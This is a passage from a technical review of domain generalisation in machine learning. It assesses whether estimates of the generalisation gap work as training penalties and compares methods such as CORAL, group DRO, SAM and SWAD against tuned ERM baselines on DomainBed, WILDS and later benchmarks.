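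None of these 12,000 networks was trained with a penalty on divergence. The study therefore shows that divergence is a poor predictor of which such networks will transfer, but it doesn't show what happens when training deliberately reduces divergence. In the adaptation experiments on office objects, deliberately reducing divergence raised target accuracy substantially.

### Measures that move while the error stays still

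A useful measure should change little when the test error changes little. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, show that many measures do not meet this requirement. They trained a ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate, which barely affected the test error.

With SGD and a small training set, the path norm was about 100,000, and it fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 and fluctuated. Lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it to between 100,000 and a million. The path norm ranked fourth in the table from the 2019 study, with a respectable Ψ of 0.311, but a ranking score is insensitive to such jumps because it depends only on which of two values is larger. The strength of a penalty depends on the values themselves, so a weight $\lambda$ that suits SGD could be wrong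 by a factor of a million for Adam.

The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training image. It fell slowly with SGD and rose with Adam, though the test error stayed on a similar scale.

Zhang and Louis prove that some of this movement is unrelated to what a network computes. In networks whose output does not depend on the overall scale of the weights, training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives the same predictions at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitable schedule of weight decay. Measures that depend on the size of the weights can still differ between the two runs by orders of magnitude.

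A PAC-Bayes measure from the same family as those in the 2019 study was much steadier, but its values were nearly identical for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, even though the actual errors differ widely. It varied with the size of the training set but not with the difficulty of the problem. This is a worrying defect in a measure meant to anticipate domain shift, because a different domain can be difficult in much the same way.

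One bound tracked both the difficulty of the dataset and the benefit of more data. It uses the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. The bound may be the best forecast in the study, but it cannot serve as a training penalty because this probability does not depend on the trained weights.

### A penalty that needed to know the future

A study of financial markets provides an example in which the form of the gap is known exactly. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, treats a market as a mixture of calm days and crisis days. Let $c_S$ be the share of crisis days in the training period and $c_T$ the share in the later period. If each kind of day stays the same, then

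$$L_T - L_S = (c_T - c_S)(L_{\text{crisis}} - L_{\text{calm}}).$$

Suppose 20% of training days and 50% of later days are crisis days, and a model's error rate is 46% on calm days and 52% on crisis days. Its error rate then rises by 0.3 × 6, or 1.8 percentage points, in the later period. The loss on later crisis days is unknown during training, so Poudel replaces the 6-point difference with half the divergence between calm and crisis inputs. The penalty is this value multiplied by the size of the change in the share of crisis days.

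The test used ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. Five kinds of model learned from eight years of prices to predict whether an index would rise the next day, with the following two years as the target. When the penalty used the actual share of crisis days in those two years, its rank correlation with the size of the realised gap was 0.729 across 84 such periods (95% interval 0.635 to 0.801). The correlation was 0.084, with an interval that included zero, when that share was estimated from the training period.

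The correlation of 0.729 is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because some correlation was almost guaranteed. The half-divergence varied little from about 0.93, so the penalty was almost proportional to the change in composition, and the realised gap contains that same change as a factor.

The 0.084 also has a partly technical explanation. Poudel used the probability that a calm day is followed by a crisis day in place of the future share of crisis days. If that probability is only 1% and a crisis ends on any given day with probability 3%, about 25% of days are crisis days in the long run. A better substitute is hard to find, though, because the obvious forecast, that the share will stay the same, makes the penalty zero. A classifier could tell calm days from crisis days almost perfectly, but this did not help predict how many of each would follow.

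Even a correct forecast would not have produced a training penalty, because all five models in a given period share the same value.

### Why correlation does not justify a penalty

Even a measure that correlated well with the generalisation gap under domain shift could be a bad penalty, because the correlation describes networks trained without the penalty. Once the measure is part of the objective, gradient descent lowers it in whatever way increases training loss least, which may leave the gap unchanged or make it larger.

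One such route is to scale up the classifier's scores, which also inflates the accuracy that ATC predicts. For example, a two-class model with a single weight $w$ and a single input $x$ has loss $\ln(1 + e^{-wx})$ when the first class is correct. The training example is at $x = 1$ and a target example is at $x = -1$, both in the first class, so the model misclassifies the target example for any positive $w$.

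| Quantity | $w = 2$ | $w = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.127 | under 0.0000001 |
| Sharpness, if the weight can change by 5% | 0.012 | under 0.0000001 |
| Input gradient on the training example | 0.24 | under 0.0000001 |
| Loss on the target example | 2.13 | 20.0 |

The gap in accuracy is the same for both weights. Sharpness and the input gradient, which ranked highest in the comparison on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P, fall almost to zero while the gap in loss rises from 2.0 to 20. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the same weakness of adaptive sharpness in a linear model with no training errors. They remove it by dividing the scores by their spread across classes, but this did not improve their correlations on ImageNet.

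The ranking studies could easily miss the problem. The 2019 study stopped every network at nearly the same training loss, which also limited how much the scale of the scores varied. That makes sense for comparing finished networks, but training with a penalty doesn't hold the loss fixed, so the scale can vary more.

Dziugaite and colleagues give a similar example with support vector machines, classifiers that look for the widest margin between two classes. The norm of the learned weights gives a bound on their error, and this bound may be close to the real error. But halving all the weights after training changes no prediction. The norm is small because the classes are far apart, so shrinking it afterwards does not separate them further.

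A correlation can also mislead when one setting, such as the learning rate, affects both the measure and the gap. Penalising sharpness at a fixed learning rate might then have no effect on the gap. Jiang and colleagues tried to rule out such common causes by checking whether a measure was still informative about the gap once they knew any two of the seven hyperparameters. Their best sharpness measure still removed at least 5.4% of the uncertainty about which of two networks had the larger gap, about as much as the true gap did with 5 points of noise added. This suggests that sharpness is more than a stand-in for one or two settings. But they could not fix all seven at once, because nothing would have been left to vary.

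A poor correlation doesn't rule out a useful penalty either. The norm of the weights had a Ψ of only 0.052, yet Jiang and colleagues note that penalising it directly can improve generalisation. The spectral bound, which roughly measures how fast a network's output can change, ranked networks mostly in the wrong order, but Zhang and Louis cite work in which limiting that rate often improved results on new data. Comparing networks that differ in depth or dropout is a different experiment from changing the penalty on one network.

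Training with the penalty is the more direct experiment, but a failure can also be ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons. The penalty may make the objective so hard to minimise that training never lowers the measure. Or gradient descent may already favour networks with a low value of the measure, so the penalty changes little even if a low value does reduce the gap.

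## Comparisons with plain regularisation

Nearly every developer who has trained networks with one of these penalties reports a gain over plain training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM). But ERM's score depends on settings such as the learning rate, weight decay and length of training, and developers have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. Comparisons are therefore most informative when researchers tune both methods equally.

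### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the first large comparison of this kind in 2020 and called their test suite DomainBed. It covers the five standard image datasets, plus Coloured MNIST and a set of rotated digits. For each hidden domain, they trained every algorithm with 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the study twice with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for each of the three rules for choosing settings.

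| Method | Source validation | Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | Oracle (target labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

In this comparison, CORAL, MMD and DANN match the source domains to one another. No algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any of the model-selection rules. MMD has the largest lead in the table, 0.9 points under cross-validation, but this comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. ERM is slightly ahead on the other six datasets.

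The tuned ERM also beat the best previously published results on four datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training data. They add that the competing methods might improve with the same techniques, so their result does not refute the earlier papers.

Averages over all seven datasets slightly understate the differences between the methods. With source validation, every method scores between 51.5% and 52.0% on Coloured MNIST and between 97.9% and 98.1% on the rotated digits, so these two datasets hardly distinguish them. When only the other five are averaged, group DRO's deficit grows from 1.5 to 2.0 points and CORAL's lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3.

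### WILDS

Sketches and recoloured digits are convenient for research, but classifying them has few practical uses. *WILDS* (2020) collects ten datasets whose shifts arise in practice, such as new hospitals, camera locations and software projects. The researchers chose datasets on which plain training loses a lot of accuracy under the shift. They compared ERM with CORAL, group DRO and invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The table shows six of the ten datasets. Performance measures differ between rows, but higher is always better.

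| Data | Measure | ERM | CORAL | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-trap pictures | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 23.9 |
| Tissue slides | Average accuracy | 70.3 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
| Satellite images | Worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.8 |
| Product reviews | Accuracy at the 10th percentile | 53.8 | 52.9 | 53.3 |
| Python code | Accuracy on method and class names | 67.9 | 65.9 | 65.9 |
| Online comments | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 65.6 | 70.0 |

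The researchers chose the penalty weights on a separate labelled validation set with a shift similar to the test set's, such as pictures from a third group of cameras. This was an advantage the penalties would often lack in practice. Even so, the penalties produced a clear gain only on the online comments.

The worst group on that dataset is a minority in the training data, so the shift is a change in proportions, as group DRO assumes. CORAL gained almost 10 points and IRM slightly more than 10, but *WILDS* attributes both gains to their implementations, which showed the network the minority group more often. An appendix also reports that plain training with equal sampling from the classes or groups reaches worst-group accuracy in the high 60s, so balancing alone is enough to achieve most of group DRO's 14-point gain.

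### Re-evaluations with newer networks

Both benchmarks are old and mostly use networks that are small by current standards. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reruns ten algorithms on two networks pretrained on unlabelled images, a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It tries 10 random combinations of settings for each algorithm, then runs the best combination twice more. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) uses OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP pretrained on 400 million captioned images. It takes each method's settings from that method's developers instead of searching equally for all methods, so its comparison is less even.

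| Method | ResNet-50, pretrained without labels | ViT-B/16, pretrained without labels | ViT-B/16, OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.7 | 71.8 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 67.8 | 71.9 | 65.0 |
| MMD | 65.9 | 67.0 | – |
| Group DRO | 64.9 | 71.3 | – |
| Fishr | 65.4 | 71.8 | – |
| SAGM | – | – | 67.3 |
| SWAD | 69.0 | 73.8 | 72.2 |

The last column isn't directly comparable with the other two, because the 2023 study replaced TerraIncognita with NICO++.

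Fishr and group DRO never beat ERM in these tests. CORAL's 2.1-point gain with the ResNet-50 comes mostly from OfficeHome, where it scored 62.6% against ERM's 57.3%, a difference far larger than the reported errors of 0.3. With the vision transformer, CORAL was 0.2 points behind ERM on the same dataset, so the gain evidently depends on the network.

OpenCLIP scored 71.5% without any fine-tuning, and plain training on the source domains lowered that by 6 points. SAGM, which adds a sharpness penalty, recovered 1.8 of those points. The two methods that did best in this comparison keep the network close to its pretrained state and don't estimate loss on another domain. MIRO, which ties the network's features to the pretrained ones, reached 75.0%. CLIPood, which averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and also uses CLIP's text encoder, reached 78.1%.

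A newer comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, is more favourable to gap estimates than its summary suggests. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They tried the default settings and 10 random alternatives for ERM and eight other methods, and chose each method's settings using source data. Two of the eight resemble penalties in earlier sections. JAT trains the features against domain classifiers, as DANN does, and CMRF adapts sharpness-aware minimisation to several kinds of input. The table gives accuracy, averaged over four combinations of inputs for the first two rows. The last column is for a model trained on the target domain.

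| Task | ERM | JAT | CMRF | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens | 60.8 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 72.6 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 65.1 | 66.4 | 66.9 | 89.2 |
| Motor faults | 69.9 | 70.9 | 74.9 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment in video clips | 65.6 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM and that none is best in every case. Yet CMRF and JAT both had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of dataset and inputs. These ten results are not independent, since eight come from two datasets, and the tables omit the spread between runs. CMRF also transfers information between the inputs, which may matter more than flatness. JAT is closer to a pure distance penalty, so its smaller gains are better evidence for gap estimates.

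### The claim that nothing beats ERM

In ODP-Bench, their 2025 benchmark of error predictors, Yu and colleagues write that no current algorithm has empirically shown a significant improvement over ERM, citing the 2020 DomainBed study and one other paper. This is too strong as a claim about all algorithms, because SWAD came first on every leaderboard and beat ERM by 2.0 to 3.3 points in the 2023 re-evaluation, of which Yu is also the first author.

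The statement fits gap estimates better, because SWAD contains no such estimate. CORAL's result on OfficeHome and JAT's results are exceptions, but CORAL's depended on the network and nobody has yet repeated JAT's.

Recent papers continue to report gains with CLIP. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports 79.0% on the five standard datasets, against 74.3% for ERM. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) reports a rise from 77.0% to 78.1% on three datasets. Both results come from the methods' developers, and neither tests a gap penalty, because the methods merge models or guide them with prompts.

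Gains also tend to shrink as the pretrained network improves. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes a version of ERM that receives domain information. On PACS, this raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small DINOv2 network, but only from 96.1% to 96.3% with a large one. With a linear classifier trained on the large CLIP network, ERM scored 98.6% with or without domain information, the same as the specialised method that the paper lists as the state of the art.

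*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) compares several methods with *linear probing*, which trains only the last layer of a pretrained network. On networks where linear probing already did well, other leading methods often had almost no advantage over it or did worse. The paper reports that its own method was the exception, staying ahead on every network.

### Tuning and baselines

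The way researchers choose settings can create an apparent gain by itself. *SAND-mask* (2021) reports that ERM scored 46.1% on TerraIncognita with source validation and 53.0% with the oracle rule. A new method that adds nothing to ERM could therefore appear to gain almost 7 points if its oracle result were compared with ERM's source-validation result.

In one test on NICO++, Yu and colleagues found that choosing settings on target data raised accuracy by 1.3 points over choosing them on source data. The advantage fell to 0.7 points when the same settings had to serve three target domains at once, so they recommend testing each trained network on several hidden domains. Even 0.7 points is as large as many of the differences between methods. Researchers can also leak target information without choosing settings on target data, by picking a search range that they already know works on the target.

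A poor search range can also hide a gain. In an older leaderboard that Yu and colleagues reproduce, MMD scored 23.4% on DomainNet and ERM scored 40.9%. For their own runs, they lowered the range for MMD's penalty weight from 0.1–10 to 0.01–1 because the training loss did not fall with the old range. MMD and ERM then both scored 39.3%. They also changed the pretrained network, so the range may not explain the whole difference, but the 23.4% is not a reliable measure of the penalty's effect.

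Equal search budgets can favour plain regularisation, because a penalty adds at least one setting to tune. Suppose a tenth of the combinations of ordinary settings work well. Twenty random trials then have an 88% chance of including at least one. If a penalty also needs a weight from the right quarter of its range, the chance falls to 40%. The need for extra tuning is a legitimate objection to a method, but a test of whether the underlying estimate is useful should allow for it.

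Weak baselines are the more common problem. IB-ERM adds a penalty that limits how much information features carry. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists IB-ERM's published result on TerraIncognita beside a new run.

| Result on TerraIncognita | ERM | IB-ERM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 46.1 | 56.4 | 10.3 |
| Rerun under one protocol | 49.0 | 50.3 | 1.3 |

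When the researchers ran both methods themselves, ERM scored 2.9 points higher and IB-ERM scored 6.1 points lower. On OfficeHome, their run of IB-ERM scored 1.5 points below ERM.

Baselines for large networks vary even more. On the five standard datasets, ERM averages 65.5% in the OpenCLIP comparison and 74.3% in the paper on merging models. The pretrained networks are probably not identical, but they score almost the same without fine-tuning, at 71.5% and 70.3% respectively. Plain fine-tuning therefore lowers the average in the OpenCLIP comparison and raises it in the merging paper. Most methods in the OpenCLIP comparison score below the merging paper's ERM baseline.

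### Compute and random variation

SAM computes two gradients per step, so over 5,000 steps it uses 10,000 gradients while ERM uses 5,000. A fair baseline could train for longer or average more checkpoints. When Cho and colleagues trained several optimisers for three times as long, GENIE lost much of its lead over SAM, so the stopping point can strongly affect the comparison.

In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) tested longer training for plain ERM. Up to four times as many steps, with an automatic learning-rate schedule, raised the average accuracy of their improved version of ERM from 68.4% to 68.9%. In Song and colleagues' compiled results, SAM's average gain over ERM was 0.7 points. Extra training might account for much of that gain, but weight averaging also helped the longer runs, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

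The number of training runs also matters. DIWA, which averages the weights of many separately trained networks, needed 60 runs and about 15 times the computation of the shorter version of ERM++ to reach 68.0%.

Differences between runs can be larger than the gains. On the tissue slides in *WILDS*, the standard deviation between runs was 6.4 points for ERM and 7.7 for CORAL, so even CORAL's 11-point deficit is uncertain. Yu and colleagues left TerraIncognita out of their new leaderboards because its results fluctuated too much. This weakens the evidence for GENIE, whose average lead over its closest rival came mostly from that dataset.

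### Target domains in the pretraining data

Pretraining data may already include images from the hidden domain. For ERM++, Teterwak and colleagues sampled 200 images from each dataset and looked for near-exact copies in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images of the kind used to train CLIP. They found copies of 9% of the sampled images from PACS, 8% from OfficeHome and 7.5% from DomainNet, but none from VLCS or TerraIncognita.

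Removing the copies would not solve the problem, because other drawings of horses would remain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this by training CLIP on 57 million natural images, after filtering out drawings, paintings and other renditions. This network did much worse on renditions than CLIP usually does. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle a new style therefore comes from training on that style.

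This can create a gain for any method that disturbs the pretrained features less than ERM does. Yu and colleagues saw the same effect with a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. On OfficeHome, linear probing, which leaves most of the network unchanged, scored 67.9%, compared with 65.5% for full training. That is a larger gain than many published methods achieve. With networks pretrained without labels, linear probing no longer scored higher than full training.

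Familiar targets can also hide a gain, since a network that already reaches 98% accuracy has little room to improve. Teterwak and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems by splitting the test images according to how well the pretrained OpenCLIP model matched each image with the text of its label. They discarded images with very low match scores, many of which had wrong labels, and images with very high match scores, which often contained the label as written text.

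| Method | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| SAGM | 73.2 | 46.9 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on all domains | 91.0 | 75.8 |

SAGM outperforms ERM only on the well-matched images. On the poorly matched ones, where a network has to learn something new from the source domains, SAGM matches ERM, and CORAL does worse. This counts against both penalties, although the split is specific to OpenCLIP and the threshold is somewhat subjective, as Teterwak and colleagues acknowledge. SWAD and CLIPood improve on ERM for both kinds of image.

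### Simple rivals

The best-documented simple rival is ERM++. It keeps the ordinary training loss and changes the rest of the procedure:

1. Train with a validation set to find a suitable training length and learning-rate schedule.
2. Train again on all the source data, including the validation images.
3. Start from a better pretrained network.
4. Train the new last layer alone for a few hundred steps before training the other layers.
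5. Let the normalisation layers use statistics from each training batch.
6. Average the weights over the course of training.

With a ResNet-50 and better pretrained weights than usual, ERM++ averaged 68.9% accuracy on the five standard datasets, compared with 64.2% for ordinary ERM and 66.9% for SWAD. With the usual weights, it still reached 67.6%.

Weight averaging contributed most, and without it average accuracy fell to 65.9%. (The figures for the five datasets average only 63.9%, so there is probably a misprint.) Leaving out the second round of training on all the data lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while the other changes added between 0.2 and 1.3 points each. ERM++'s developers had reasons to make it look good, and they copied many of the competing figures from earlier papers. But the result is hard to dismiss, because weight averaging also did well in the independent tests of SWAD.

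ERM++ also shows that other methods can help less when the baseline is stronger. Adding MIRO to ordinary ERM raised average accuracy by 1.7 points, but adding it to ERM++ raised it by 0.5. For DIWA the gain fell from 3.8 points to 0.4. No gap penalty from the earlier sections was tested in this way. Such a test would be useful because SAM and weight averaging both favour flat regions, so their gains may well overlap.

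Evidence on the other simple methods is thinner:

- **Weight decay and early stopping.** The DomainBed search for ERM includes weight decay, dropout, the learning rate and the batch size, so its ERM results already reflect this tuning. But the study does not report what tuning weight decay alone contributes. ERM++ uses no weight decay at all, so strong weight decay does not seem necessary for good results on these datasets. That differs from group DRO on CelebA, which needed it.
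- **Augmentation.** Mixup, which blends training images, gained 0.1 points in DomainBed, and 0.6 and 0.1 in the two re-evaluations with networks pretrained without labels. Augmentation during pretraining did more. In tests for ERM++, a ResNet-50 pretrained with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of an image, scored 68.4%, and one with the standard weights 66.6%.
- **Balancing.** Each training batch for ERM++ contains the same number of images from every source domain. The plain baseline thus already uses domain labels to balance the data. For rare groups, balancing came close to group DRO on Waterbirds as well as on the online comments in *WILDS*. The method for choosing settings matters here too. Yu and colleagues cite work by Idrissi and colleagues, who found that choosing by average accuracy can give much worse results than choosing by worst-group accuracy.
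- **A nuclear-norm penalty on features.** This would penalise the nuclear norm of a batch's features, instead of rewarding that of its predictions, and so push the network to use fewer independent features. It needs no domain labels or target data. None of the re-evaluations includes it.

### Gains over tuned ERM

The next table gives the average gains in percentage points. "Missing" means that no comparison in this section includes the method. Where there are several figures, they follow the order of the studies in the last column.

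| Method | Extra information used | Gain over ERM | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaReg | Domain labels | Missing | – |
| SAM | None, but twice the gradients | Missing | – |
| SAGM | None, but extra gradients | +1.8 (recommended settings) | Teterwak and colleagues, 2024 |
| CORAL | Domain labels | +0.2; +2.1 and +0.1 | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz; Yu and colleagues, 2023 |
| MMD | Domain labels | −0.2; +0.2 and −4.8 | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz; Yu and colleagues, 2023 |
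| DANN, source domains only | Domain labels | −0.6 | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz |
| JAT | Domain labels | +0.5 to +3.2, by dataset | Dong and colleagues |
| DANN and MDD with target images | Unlabelled target data | Missing | – |
| Group DRO | Domain or group labels | −1.5; −0.8 and −0.5; +14.0 on online comments (balancing alone gives most of this) | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz; Yu and colleagues, 2023; *WILDS* |
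| V-REx, Hessian alignment | Domain labels | Missing (developers' tests only) | – |
| MLDG | Domain labels | −0.2 | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz |
| Fishr | Domain labels | −0.3 and 0.0 | Yu and colleagues, 2023 |
| GENIE | None | Missing (developers' tests only) | – |
| Penalties on predicted target error | Unlabelled target data | Missing | – |
| SWAD (no gap estimate) | None | +3.3 and +2.0 | Yu and colleagues, 2023 |
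| ERM++ (no gap estimate) | None | +4.7 | Its developers |

The missing entries for methods that use target images matter most. These methods reported the largest gains, and they use information that ERM lacks, so some of their advantage would probably remain after better tuning. But a fair comparison would also have to let ERM use the unlabelled images in some simpler way.

### Isolating the estimate

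Even a gain over well-tuned ERM would not show that the estimate itself was useful, because almost any penalty might reduce overfitting a little. A better experiment would compare the penalty with a sham version that has the same form and strength but contains no information about the shift.

For penalties that compare source domains, such as V-REx, CORAL and Fishr, a sham version could assign the training images to groups at random, keeping the number and size of the groups the same. Shi and colleagues did this for Fish, and its accuracy fell slightly on two of three image datasets. For DANN with target images, the sham version could give the domain classifier random labels. SAM uses no information about the shift, but a sham version could move the weights the same distance in a random direction. This would at least test whether it matters that SAM moves them in the direction that most increases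 the loss.

The real and sham penalties also need to be equally strong. Suppose the losses on three source domains are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, with a variance of 0.047. Random groups of the same images might have losses of 0.39, 0.40 and 0.41, with a variance of 0.00007. With the same $\lambda$, the V-REx penalty would be about 700 times smaller for the random groups, so the sham would have almost no effect. One solution is to rescale the sham's gradient at every step to the length that the real penalty's gradient would have. This could amplify noise and damage training, so the experiment also needs runs without any penalty.

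The full procedure could work like this:

1. Start from a strong baseline with weight averaging and a tuned training length.
2. Train it with the real penalty, with the sham and with no penalty, and allow each version the same number of gradient computations and random trials.
3. Choose all settings on source data.
4. Use several hidden domains that the pretraining data do not cover, and the same random seeds for all versions.
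5. Compare accuracy and loss on the hidden domains, seed by seed.

If the real penalty outperforms the sham penalty, the information about domains is useful. If both improve on the unpenalised baseline by the same amount, the benefit comes from regularisation in general, and a regulariser that needs less compute might do as well.

An experiment comparing gap-estimate penalties with plain regularisation would need more runs than most studies use. If the difference between paired runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a true gain of 1 point with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 18 pairs, and detecting a gain of half a point takes about 71.
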